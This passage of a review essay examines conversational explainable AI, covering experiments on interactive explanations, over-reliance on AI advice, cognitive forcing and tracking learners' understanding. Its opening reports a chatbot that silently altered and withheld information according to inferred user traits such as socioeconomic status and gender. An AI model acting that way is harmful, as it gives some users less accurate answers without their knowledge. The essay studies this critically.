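Participants used the controls to correct the chatbot and to find out how it would treat someone else. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status lower, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people received more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Nearly half noticed a biased response. Several found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's assumptions, especially wrong ones, but most wanted to see them anyway. Most participants were students or researchers,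 so other people might react differently.

These results are encouraging for agentic interpretability because language models form a user model without being asked to, and people can inspect and correct it. They are also worrying because the user model can make the chatbot less informative. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A chatbot that judged a user to be uneducated might simplify its explanations of itself in the same way, and without a dashboard the user would have no way of knowing. Kim and colleagues cite this study when they warn that a user model may affect behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

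### Testing a method that includes the learner

When an explanation is a conversation, researchers can't test it on its own as they could a chart, because it doesn't exist until somebody takes part. Kim and colleagues describe the human as "entangled" in the method.

Zhu and colleagues add that people type different things and the model replies in different ways, so there are far too many possible conversations to benchmark systematically. If each of ten turns could go just three ways, there would be 59,049 possible conversations. A method that worked for the first 50 editors might fail with the next because the conversation took a path nobody had tried.

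Kim and colleagues reply that researchers can test what people can do after the conversation. To test learning, they could use forward simulation, in which the editor predicts which of two new stories the model will rank higher and the researchers compare the predictions with the model's rankings. Where they can't query the model's concept directly, they could measure success at a task, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. If the goal is to improve the model, they could check whether it behaves better afterwards. But Kim and colleagues accept that this last test may measure only improvement, which other methods might achieve more easily without teaching anyone anything.

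Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users during development. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses language models to judge whether AI agents can interpret a statistical model, acknowledges that it is unclear how well such tests measure interpretability to humans. Machine-only synonyms are a good reason for caution, because a simulated editor might pass the test by learning from "lack" that the model prefers short stories, even though the word would baffle a real editor.

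Another objection is that models often don't know why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers who form correct sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. But they argue that the editor and the model can investigate together. The editor might ask the model to rank the same story rewritten in plainer prose, then a version with a different ending. This is one of the better arguments for the proposal, because the editor learns from the rankings the model produces and doesn't have to trust its explanation of them.

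The investigation will still miss anything that neither side tries, which is one reason Kim and colleagues prefer inspective methods for safety-critical work. They also suggest using the results of those methods in the conversation. For example, the editor's model could discuss a diagram of its internal features that researchers had already tested.

### When the model knows more than the learner

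Kim and colleagues wanted researchers to start soon, while models were largely cooperative and their knowledge was "not yet predominantly superhuman". By the end of 2026, that description no longer fit mathematics, where AI systems had solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Progress has been less even in other fields, so models' knowledge as a whole may still not be predominantly superhuman, but people can no longer assume that they will have time to develop these methods before they need them.

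This strengthens the case for the proposal, because there is more to learn, but it also makes the teaching harder to check. The editor can at least judge whether the model's comments on a story make sense, but a learner who can't follow the subject has to rely on the teacher. An explanation may be wrong even when it is confident and well adapted to the learner.

Mathematics is easier than most subjects in this respect, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. The proof serves as a fixed explanation, and a mathematician can compare the model's conversational answers with it. But a checked proof shows only that the theorem is true. A mathematician may verify every step and still not see why the approach worked or where else it might work. A model that could identify which steps the mathematician found mysterious could help, and the mathematician could test their new understanding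 by using the method on another problem.

Even then, the mathematician would have learned mathematics from the model and might know little about the model itself. Kim and colleagues hope that learning a system's concepts will also help people understand the system. That is plausible for AlphaZero, whose concepts determine its moves, but someone who has mastered a language model's proof may be no better at predicting how the model will rank stories or advise a traveller.

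## Do people understand and judge a system better after an interactive explanation?

Several experiments have tested interactive explanations on people, with mixed results. Some measured understanding, usually by asking people to predict what a system would do. Others measured judgement, which includes knowing when to reject the system's advice. Someone who understands a system may still judge it badly. For example, a lender who could predict every output of the bank's model might still copy all its mistakes.

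### Choosing questions instead of reading a report

In an early experiment, Cheng and colleagues (2019) gave people an interface that let them change a model's inputs and see how its prediction changed, then tested how well they understood the model. Mindlin and colleagues object that the study did not measure what participants could already guess.

In their own experiment, the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. Participants first guessed the answer for ten people. For each of ten further cases, they then made a guess, saw the model's prediction with explanations, and tried to predict its output for a slightly altered case. Finally, they predicted the model's output for each of the original ten people.

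One group received all the explanations for each case as a report. The other group clicked on questions, such as which facts mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed, and the answers appeared in a chat window.

The groups did about equally well at the start, but the interactive group did better at the end. The published statistics imply that a random member of the interactive group would outscore a random member of the other group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.004, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.007). The interactive group did not rate its own understanding significantly higher, so self-ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

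The main weakness is that Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded people who rushed or failed attention checks, which is normal, but also anyone who justified a final prediction by "work-life balance", a feature they had filled with random values. Everyone given the report could read that this feature mattered least, while people in the interactive group had to ask. The rule may therefore have removed more weak learners from the interactive group than from the report group, which would exaggerate the interactive group's advantage.

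Within the interactive group, people who asked more questions about individual features understood the model better (a correlation of 0.51). These questions may be especially informative, or keen participants may both ask more of them and understand the model better. The best performers relied heavily on what-if questions about a single feature but rated them the least useful.

### Talking to a hidden expert

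In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) let people ask anything they liked rather than click on preset questions. Their 120 participants saw five images that three neural networks had labelled identically. Each label came with a picture showing which parts of the image had influenced the network. Participants used these pictures to choose the network they thought would be most accurate on new images. A good choice might be a network that recognised a Siamese cat by its head and body, not by the background.

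Half the participants then discussed an example with what they believed was a chatbot. In fact, human experts in explainable AI were typing the replies. The other half spent 15 minutes rereading the explanation. Everyone then repeated the original test:

| Type of explanation | Activity | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Rereading | 37% | 40% |
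| Grad-CAM (a heatmap) | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM (a heatmap) | Rereading | 81% | 79% |

With LIME, people who reread the explanation scored only a little above the 33% expected from random guessing, while those who talked to an expert did considerably better. People who talked to an expert also reported more understanding and more trust in the explanations.

The experiment shows that a knowledgeable person can help people use an explanation. It doesn't show that a machine could do the same, or that the help has to be a conversation. The experts gave people new information, while the control group only looked again at material they had already failed to understand. Many of the 397 questions participants asked were about the basics of machine learning or how the explanation methods worked, and a well-written guide could have answered a lot of them.

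### Chatbots and written answers

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, compared a chatbot with a written guide. Their 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with help from a prediction model. The researchers had deliberately trained this model on too little data, so that it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. Everyone saw the same charts of how each feature affected the prediction. One group could also consult written questions and answers about the charts, and the other could ask a language model that had access to the prediction model.

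After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants lost access to the guide or chatbot and made predictions for new cases. They then answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong:

| | Chatbot | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 | 121 (the model alone) |
| Correct answers about how the model worked | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
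| Correct answers about where it went wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Both groups beat the model, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a useful benefit or a similar amount of harm, so Kruschel and colleagues are too confident in expecting that a much larger sample would still show no significant difference. Calculated from their statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's effect on understanding the model runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 15 better. Participants made only modest use of the help available, so many may have had little experience of either format.

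A study that tests a poor chatbot could also miss the benefits of a good one. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took an existing chatbot that explained a diabetes model and used a language model to replace the part that interpreted questions and wrote replies. They kept the diabetes model and its explanations the same. The original chatbot often lost track of the conversation. When a user asked what would happen if a patient's glucose was 50, then asked "What if it was 105?", it changed the patient's body mass index to 105 instead of the glucose.

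Thirty people used both versions to answer multiple-choice questions. Of the questions they didn't mark as impossible to answer, they got 59% right with the original version and 92% with the new one. They also needed about half as many turns per correct answer with the new version.

But participants could use the chatbot throughout, and many questions were about facts it could look up, such as the model's prediction for a certain patient. The experiment therefore shows that people could get answers more easily, but not whether they could predict the model's behaviour afterwards. Both versions were chatbots, so it also doesn't show whether either works better than a fixed explanation. The language model introduced a new risk, since 6% to 9% of its replies in separate tests were not fully faithful to the information it had retrieved.

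### Following bad advice

The largest of these experiments looked at judgement as well as understanding. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants made a decision on their own, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their mind. The advice was right in seven cases and wrong in three. There were five groups:

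- Advice only: no explanation.
- Dashboard: a menu of five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and what-if queries.
- Button chatbot: the same explanations, which people reached by choosing questions.
- Steered chatbot: a button chatbot that drew attention to the features each person had relied on in their own decision.
- Language-model chatbot: the same explanations, but people could ask questions in their own words.

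He and colleagues' hypothesis test did not support the claim in their abstract that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding than the dashboard. People who used the button chatbots rated their understanding slightly higher on some questions, but not significantly so. On the one objective measure of understanding, the language-model group scored significantly lower than the other three groups that received explanations.

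For that measure, participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decision, and the researchers scored how highly those features ranked in the SHAP explanation of the AI's advice. This is an awkward test of understanding, because someone who knew how the model worked but disagreed with it would get a low score. Disagreement is probably not the main reason for the language-model group's result, though, since the group's final decisions matched the AI's advice 89% of the time.

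The clearest differences were in how people used the advice:

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Steered chatbot | Language-model chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Score for accepting good advice | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Score for self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

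The self-reliance score covers only cases in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong:

self-reliance = correct decisions the person kept ÷ correct decisions that the AI's advice contradicted

Self-reliance is the share of a person's correct initial decisions that they keep after the AI gives wrong advice. If someone correctly rejects three applicants, the AI recommends approving all three, and the person keeps only one rejection, their score is 1/3. Self-reliance averaged 0.57 among people who received no explanation and 0.11 among those who used the language-model chatbot. The score for accepting good advice is the share of wrong initial decisions that a person corrects after the AI gives the right advice.

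So explanations increased over-reliance, and the language-model chatbot increased it most. Accuracy hardly changed because following the AI more closely corrects some of people's mistakes but also replaces some of their correct answers with wrong ones, and these effects can cancel out. If someone disagrees with the AI about four applicants and each is right about two, the person will get two right whether they ignore all the advice or accept all of it. But their self-reliance is 1 if they ignore it and 0 if they accept it.

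Low self-reliance isn't always a sign of poor judgement. A participant who accepted every piece of advice would have got seven out of ten right, more than the average in any group. Participants needed a way to tell good advice from bad, and the explanations don't seem to have provided one. The task made it hard to tell them apart, because the AI had been highly confident in two of its three mistakes.

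The exact figures also need some caution because each person's self-reliance score rests on at most three cases. He and colleagues also added the language-model group as a follow-up, so its members may have differed from the other participants in ways that random assignment would have evened out. But all four groups that received explanations had significantly lower self-reliance than the group that received none, so the general finding doesn't depend on the language model.

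### Feeling better informed

An explanation can make people worse at rejecting bad advice. He and colleagues attribute this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something. They suggest that language models worsen this tendency because their explanations seem more plausible.

The loan experiment provides only indirect evidence of the illusion, because it did not compare people's ratings of their own understanding before and after a test, as Chromik and colleagues did. People who thought they understood the features better were no more accurate (a correlation of 0.05), but they had lower self-reliance (−0.29). This fits the illusion, but there is a simpler explanation. People generally inclined to trust automated systems tended to report more understanding and had lower self-reliance, so trust could have caused both.

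Another experiment separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel in a pattern. Students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation. They could change their answer after each step:

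| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate without making them more confident, and adding the explanation raised only their confidence. This doesn't prove the illusion either, because being confident in an answer isn't the same as believing that one understands the AI. It does show that an explanation can reassure people without helping them. The explanations were fixed, so the problem isn't limited to conversation.

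### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely think analytically about each explanation an AI system gives them. They form a general view of how competent the system is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that view. Improving the explanations won't help much if people don't examine them.

Buçinca and colleagues took their remedy from medicine, where checklists and pauses make doctors reconsider a diagnosis. They call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and tested three on a task in which people looked at a photograph of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. In one design, participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they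 saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no help.

The analysis covered 199 people. Across all the meals, the forcing designs made no difference to performance. When the AI was wrong, they helped:

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
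| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient and the best alternative | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion completely | – | 30% | 26% |

The fall from 64% to 48% was statistically significant, but the fall from 30% to 26% was not. Even with forcing, people did much worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work find both the right ingredient and the best alternative, but other people did not improve significantly on that measure.

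The results combine all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or having to click. In the loan experiment, all participants committed to a decision before they saw any advice, yet those who used the language-model chatbot still gave up most of the correct decisions that the AI contradicted. Committing first was therefore not enough to prevent over-reliance, though it might have been even worse if they had seen the advice at once.

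### Evidence for and against

A more radical remedy is to stop giving people a recommendation, as Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most decision-support systems "recommend and defend", giving an answer and then reasons to accept it. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, starts from the user's own hypotheses and provides evidence for and against each.

Suppose a loan officer is inclined to approve the refused applicant because the applicant has a good income. The bank's system could show that the income lowers the estimated risk, but that the late payments and five open loans raise it by much more. It could also give evidence about another option, such as a smaller loan. The system would not recommend a decision, so the officer would have to weigh the evidence.

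Methods such as SHAP could supply much of this evidence, so explainable AI would survive in a different role, and Miller's title is partly a joke. Miller also accepts that recommendations may sometimes work better, such as when an organisation makes decisions on a large scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, a clinical case study from 2025, adds that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

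The steered chatbot in the loan experiment was an attempt to apply evaluative AI by asking people to compare the features behind their own decision with those behind the AI's. It did not significantly improve trust or how appropriately people relied on the advice, compared with the ordinary button chatbot. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because participants still received the AI's recommendation, which Miller wants to remove.

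Withholding recommendations lowers people's accuracy when they are bad at the task. In a second puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Students who worked alone got 24.6% right, while those who saw the AI's answers, with or without extra information, got between 53.5% and 60.5%, although the AI was right only 60% of the time. Evidence for and against each option might have been much less useful to students who could not solve the puzzles.

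### When people can check the reasoning

In that experiment, three of the groups saw the AI's answer along with a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. None of these made students significantly more accurate than the answer alone. Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, which is how often people reject a wrong answer from the AI and find the right one. It was lowest with written explanations (16.2%) and highest with probabilities (37.5%), but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.055).

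They then gave 80 other students logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was again right 60% of the time. This time, the language model's explanations helped a great deal:

| What students saw | Correct answers | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Recovered from its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
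| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who read the language model's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI. They accepted more of its correct answers and rejected more of its wrong ones. Their advantage in accuracy was statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues also report significant differences in error recovery, but they give the same test statistic for both results, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

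One likely reason for the contrast is that a student can check each step of a written argument against the logic question and notice one that doesn't follow. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check because the reader has to translate it back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues mention this possibility but can't confirm it, since the experiments also used different AI models and the explanations may have differed in quality.

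These explanations were fixed, so an explanation doesn't have to be interactive to improve judgement. The result also suggests why explanations did so little in the loan experiment. A SHAP chart shows that an applicant's credit history influenced the advice but doesn't give an argument about whether this applicant will repay, so someone could understand the chart fully and still have no way to detect a mistake.

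### Why the results differ

The experiments on conversation disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they compared different things:

| Experiment | Interactive version | Compared with | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindlin and colleagues | Preset questions | Full report | Predict the model's output | Interactive better |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human expert | Rereading | Choose the best network | Interactive better |
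| Kruschel and colleagues | Language model | Written answers | Predict rentals and answer questions about the model | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues | Button and language-model chatbots | Dashboard | Judge loan applicants | No gain in accuracy; lowest self-reliance with the language model |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Language model | Older chatbot | Look up answers with the chatbot's help | Language model better |

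The apparent benefit of conversation depends heavily on the comparison group. Conversation seemed to help most when the alternative was rereading something confusing, and made no clear difference when the alternative was a guide that anticipated people's questions. The dashboard in the loan experiment was also interactive in the broad sense, since people could choose explanations and change an applicant's details, so that comparison tested whether conversation was better than a menu, not whether interaction was better than a fixed explanation.

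Mindlin and colleagues' result is harder to explain in this way, because the report they gave the other group contained everything the interactive group could ask for. Choosing questions may have made the interactive group think harder. But a full report for every case is a lot to read, and the other group may have skimmed it. A shorter report might have worked as well as the questions.

The results differ partly because the studies used different measures. Mindlin and colleagues asked people to predict the model's output, while He and colleagues asked them to judge loans. Interaction could make people better at predicting a model without making them better at noticing its mistakes, so both results could be right. The loan experiment had no forward simulation test, so it could not have shown whether people became better at predicting the model.

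Sample size may explain the rest. If the chatbot and the written guide in the bicycle experiment really differed by as much as the two formats in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, a study with 42 people would detect the difference only about four times in ten. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that conversation doesn't help.

### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would use one model and one set of explanations, and vary only how people received them. Kruschel and colleagues plan a step in this direction. Their full study will compare a chatbot, written answers and no assistance, and will separately vary the charts and the feedback. To find out whether conversation itself helps, researchers would need at least five groups:

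| Group | What people receive in addition to the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| Predictions only | Nothing |
| Report | A short, well-designed set of explanations |
| Written answers | The report and answers to common questions |
| Conversation | The report and a chatbot that can answer questions about it |
| Transcript | The report and a record of another participant's conversation |

The transcript group is the important addition because its members would read the same words as someone in the conversation group without taking part. If they learned just as much, conversation would mainly be a good way of producing explanations, and designers could publish the best transcripts as fixed explanations. If they learned less, the benefit of conversation would come from asking questions oneself or from getting answers suited to one's own confusion.

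Everyone would take a forward simulation test before and after the explanations, with new cases and no help in the final test. Some questions should be unanswerable from the explanations, as in Xuan and colleagues' study of SHAP charts, to catch people who draw unsupported conclusions. Participants would rate their understanding just before the final test and again after seeing their score. A larger fall in one group's ratings would be direct evidence that its explanation format had created a stronger illusion of explanatory depth.

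The same people would then commit to their own decisions before seeing the model's advice and deciding again. The model should make many more than three mistakes, so that each person's self-reliance score is meaningful. Researchers should also run the experiment on two tasks, one in which people can check the reasoning behind the advice and one in which they can't, to see whether the contrast between the logic questions and the visual puzzles holds when the AI model stays the same.

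If the true benefit of conversation is half of what Mindlin and colleagues found, a study would need about 210 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, or more than 2,000 across five groups and two tasks. Researchers would also have to record how long people spent. In the loan experiment, participants took an average of 34 minutes with the dashboard and 62 with the language-model chatbot, so even if conversation helps, people might gain at least as much by spending the extra half-hour with a good report.

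## Does tracking the user's understanding add anything to answering questions?

A chatbot can answer every question correctly and still fail to detect that the user has misunderstood the last answer. Supporters of conversational explanation often claim both that people benefit from asking questions and that they benefit when the explainer keeps track of what they believe. These claims need separate evidence. The experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, for instance, tested only the benefit of asking questions.

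Researchers would isolate the effect of tracking by comparing two explainers that accept the same questions, have the same information and talk to people for the same length of time. Only one would infer what each person believed and adapt its replies. In a stricter version, both would adapt their replies to a user model, but one would use a model of a different person. If people learned just as much from that explainer, tracking their own understanding would have added nothing to their learning.

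### Leaky explanations

The interviews by Xuan and colleagues suggest why answering questions may not be enough. The nine participants saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves explaining the score of a credit-card customer called Alex. Using one explanation at a time, they had to answer four questions:

- Which features mattered most?
- Did a particular feature help or hurt Alex's score?
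- What would happen if that feature increased?
- What could Alex change to raise his score from 31 to 50?

No single explanation could answer all four questions, but people rarely noticed when the information was missing. They made up a rule for reading the explanation and used it to answer.

Xuan and colleagues call an explanation leaky when a person can't interpret it correctly without knowing something it hides. They adapted the term from software engineering, where a "leaky abstraction" fails to hide all the complexity underneath it.

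The bank's SHAP chart shows that five open loans add 16 points to the applicant's risk. The applicant can use the chart to answer some questions without knowing how SHAP works, but not others. To see that late payments counted for more than open loans, they only have to compare two numbers. To decide how many loans to close, they need to know that SHAP calculates the 16 points by comparing them with other applicants, not by working out what would happen if they closed loans. Otherwise, they may assume that closing all five would remove the 16 points and leave a risk of 52%. Since the bank refuses anyone above 50%, they might give up, although closing three loans would lower the risk to 38%.

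The researchers next put all three explanations, which together answered every question, on one dashboard. People tended to rely on the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already thought. One person had ranked the features using the ICE curves, which don't show importance. The ranking seemed to match the SHAP chart, so this person concluded that the curves were a valid way to rank features.

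Finally, people talked to a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. This made the right information easier to find, but people often kept their original misunderstanding. Even after reading about SHAP, one person still treated the features in the counterfactual as the important ones. The chatbot had given a better explanation without pointing out how the person had misread the first one.

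### Correcting the mistake as well as answering

Xuan and colleagues then built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. Suppose someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature matters most. The Navigator takes four steps:

1. It identifies what the person wants to know, which is the importance of each feature.
2. It compares this with a stored description of ICE curves, covering their purpose, how the software produces them and what they can't show.
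3. It explains that the curve shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies, not how much that feature contributed to the present score.
4. It adds a SHAP chart and explains why this answers the question.

If the original explanation is enough to answer the question, the Navigator answers directly. A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, but conventional software calculates the explanations.

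The design draws on research that found people are more likely to abandon a misconception if they learn why it is wrong and what to believe instead. Xuan and colleagues tested the design with 316 people, giving each either a SHAP chart or ICE curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note. Another used a restricted chatbot that took only the first three steps, so it told people what the explanation couldn't show but didn't offer a different explanation. The third group used the full Navigator.

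People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two customers. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new customers without any help. The explanation contained the answers to four of these questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell":

| Correct answers | Explanation and note | Restricted chatbot | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
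| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With ICE curves, the full Navigator also raised scores on answerable questions by 13.4 percentage points compared with the note, so people had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" to everything. The paper's overall scores are less reliable. For the SHAP group with only a note, the table's figures imply an overall score of 44.3%, but the paper gives 49.3%.

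The gains are large, but the study doesn't show how much correcting misunderstandings adds to answering questions, because it had no group using the ordinary chatbot. Xuan and colleagues left that chatbot out because it had failed in the interviews. The study does show that answering questions adds a lot to correcting misunderstandings. The full Navigator beat the restricted chatbot by 16 points on unanswerable questions about SHAP and 26 on those about ICE. Part of the advantage over the note may come from extra practice, since people with a chatbot took about 16 minutes to complete the study and the others took 10.

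The Navigator also does very little tracking. It infers a possible misunderstanding from a single question and keeps no lasting record of what the person believes. Someone who asks about importance because they know an ICE curve can't show it will get the same correction as someone who has misread the curve.

A fixed explanation that warns everyone about the most common mistakes might provide some of the same benefit. Xuan and colleagues argue that listing every limitation would overwhelm people, but they did not test a short list. They could easily have written one, because their stored descriptions included mistakes from the interviews and the final test asked similar questions.

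### Telling a language model to track understanding

Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, came closer to isolating the effect of tracking. They analysed data from 277 people who spent up to 15 minutes learning about a topic from the open language model Llama 3.1 70B. Both groups could ask whatever they liked. For one group, the model was simply instructed to act as an explainer. For the other, it was also instructed to monitor and scaffold the person's understanding, with a definition of each term.

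| | Plain instructions | Monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | 12 min 26 s | 13 min 25 s |
| Messages from each participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Rating of how well the model monitored and adapted (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Participants' rating of their own understanding (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers about the topic | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers about applying it | 67.0% | 69.5% |

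The extra instructions led people to write more messages and made them more likely to offer information of their own, but neither test of understanding showed a significant difference. If the groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for knowledge of the topic runs from about 4 percentage points worse to 3 better, which makes a large benefit unlikely. For applying the knowledge, it runs from about 3 points worse to 8 better, so a useful benefit is still possible.

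Fichtel and colleagues noticed more very high and very low scores in the monitoring group and suggest that monitoring helped some people but not others. The evidence for this is weak because the overall spread of scores was almost the same in both groups.

The model may have tracked people badly. Fichtel and colleagues looked at 14 conversations in which someone in the monitoring group signalled confusion, and measured whether the model's next explanations were easier to read. On average, the text became about 15% simpler for two topics but 38% more complex for the third. These averages come from very few conversations, and simpler sentences are only one way to help. Still, they suggest that the experiment tested the effect of telling the model to track understanding more than the effect of tracking it well.

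The three topics were the board game Quarto, black holes and the human sleep cycle, so the experiment doesn't show how well a language model can teach people about itself.

Llama 3.1 is also an old model. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a puzzle about teaching. A simulated learner moves through a network of points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the route the learner takes and may reveal one connection. An ideal teacher uses the route to infer what the learner doesn't know, then calculates the benefit of revealing each connection:

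expected benefit = Σ (probability of each possible gap in knowledge × improvement in the learner's best route)

Suppose the learner takes a route worth 5 when one worth 12 is available. The better route needs two connections, the first leading to a reward of 2 and the second leading from there to a reward of 10. From the learner's choice, the teacher estimates a 60% chance that only the first connection is unknown, a 30% chance that only the second is, and a 10% chance that both are. Revealing a connection gains the learner 7 if it was the only one unknown, so the expected benefit is 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 for the first and 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 for the second. A teacher who ignored the learner and pointed to the biggest rewards would reveal the second.

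Most of the language models closely matched the ideal teacher's choices. The researchers then asked them to mark three connections the learner might not know before choosing which one to reveal. In an earlier experiment, this exercise had improved people's teaching, even after they stopped doing it. The language models marked sensible connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

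This suggests another possible reason for Fichtel and colleagues' result: a capable model may already take the learner's knowledge into account, so telling it to do so adds little. But the simulated learner always took the best route it knew, whereas real people get confused, guess and hide their mistakes. Even the newer models in this experiment are well behind the best at the end of 2026, and stronger models might be better at tracking real people.

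The learner also has to cooperate. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) analysed 9,490 tutoring conversations and found that real students used a chatbot's scaffolding much less than standard tests of AI tutors assume. Offering more scaffolding didn't consistently lead students to use more of it.

*Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that people contributed more of their own ideas in everyday conversations where the model gave scaffolded support, especially feedback on their attempts and explanations. This doesn't show that the support caused the difference, because people who want to learn may both contribute more and draw more support from the model.

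### Explainers that adapt from moment to moment

Other researchers have built the user model into the software instead of relying on a language model to follow instructions. *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (Robrecht, Kopp and Rothgänger, 2023) compared an explainer that adapted throughout the conversation with one whose adaptation was static and one that didn't adapt. Both adaptive versions improved general understanding, but only the one that kept adapting significantly improved deep understanding.

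*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) describes a successor, SNAPE-PM, which also teaches Quarto. It estimates how well the user understands each fact about the game and uses these estimates to decide what to say. It also estimates the user's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and cooperativeness to decide how to say it. It might draw a comparison with chess for an experienced player, or repeat the last point for someone who seems distracted. It bases its estimates on the user's questions, their clicks on happy or sad faces, how fast they type and how much they delete.

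The experiment divided 199 participants into three groups. The full version used all these estimates, and a simpler version tracked only the user's knowledge. The baseline stated each fact once and accepted no feedback. Only the full version led to significantly better understanding than the baseline, and the researchers conclude that the broader user model makes explanations more effective.

But the full version did not do significantly better than the one that tracked only knowledge. The published statistics imply that tracking knowledge alone achieved roughly 70% of the full version's gain. The comparison with the baseline also doesn't isolate the effect of tracking, because the adaptive versions let people ask questions and took almost twice as many turns (about 147, compared with 80). People may have benefited from the answers or from hearing the rules more than once.

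SNAPE-PM sometimes interpreted a question correctly but explained something else first, because its user model estimated that the user wasn't ready for the answer. This may have been sensible, but the user had no way of knowing the reason. Participants also found the full version less structured and less relevant than the baseline.

Studies of a robot that presents paintings provide a cleaner comparison. Axelsson and Skantze (2019) found that people considered an adaptive version more engaging than a non-adaptive one but remembered no more of what it had told them. *Do You Follow?* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2023) tested a later system on 43 people. Each person heard one presentation from an adaptive robot and one from a robot that treated every reaction as a sign of understanding. The adaptive robot detected nods, head shakes and speech. If someone seemed not to follow, it spoke more slowly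 and presented fewer facts at a time. If it couldn't tell, it asked questions such as "Did you get that?"

Sixty per cent of participants preferred the adaptive robot and 37% the other, but the researchers had told them in advance which robot would respond to them. On questions testing what they had learned, participants did better with the adaptive robot when the questions were general, such as the name of the painting, but worse when they were about specific details. The adaptive robot may have helped with the basics by repeating them. There were only five questions about each painting, so small differences between the presentations could have affected the scores.

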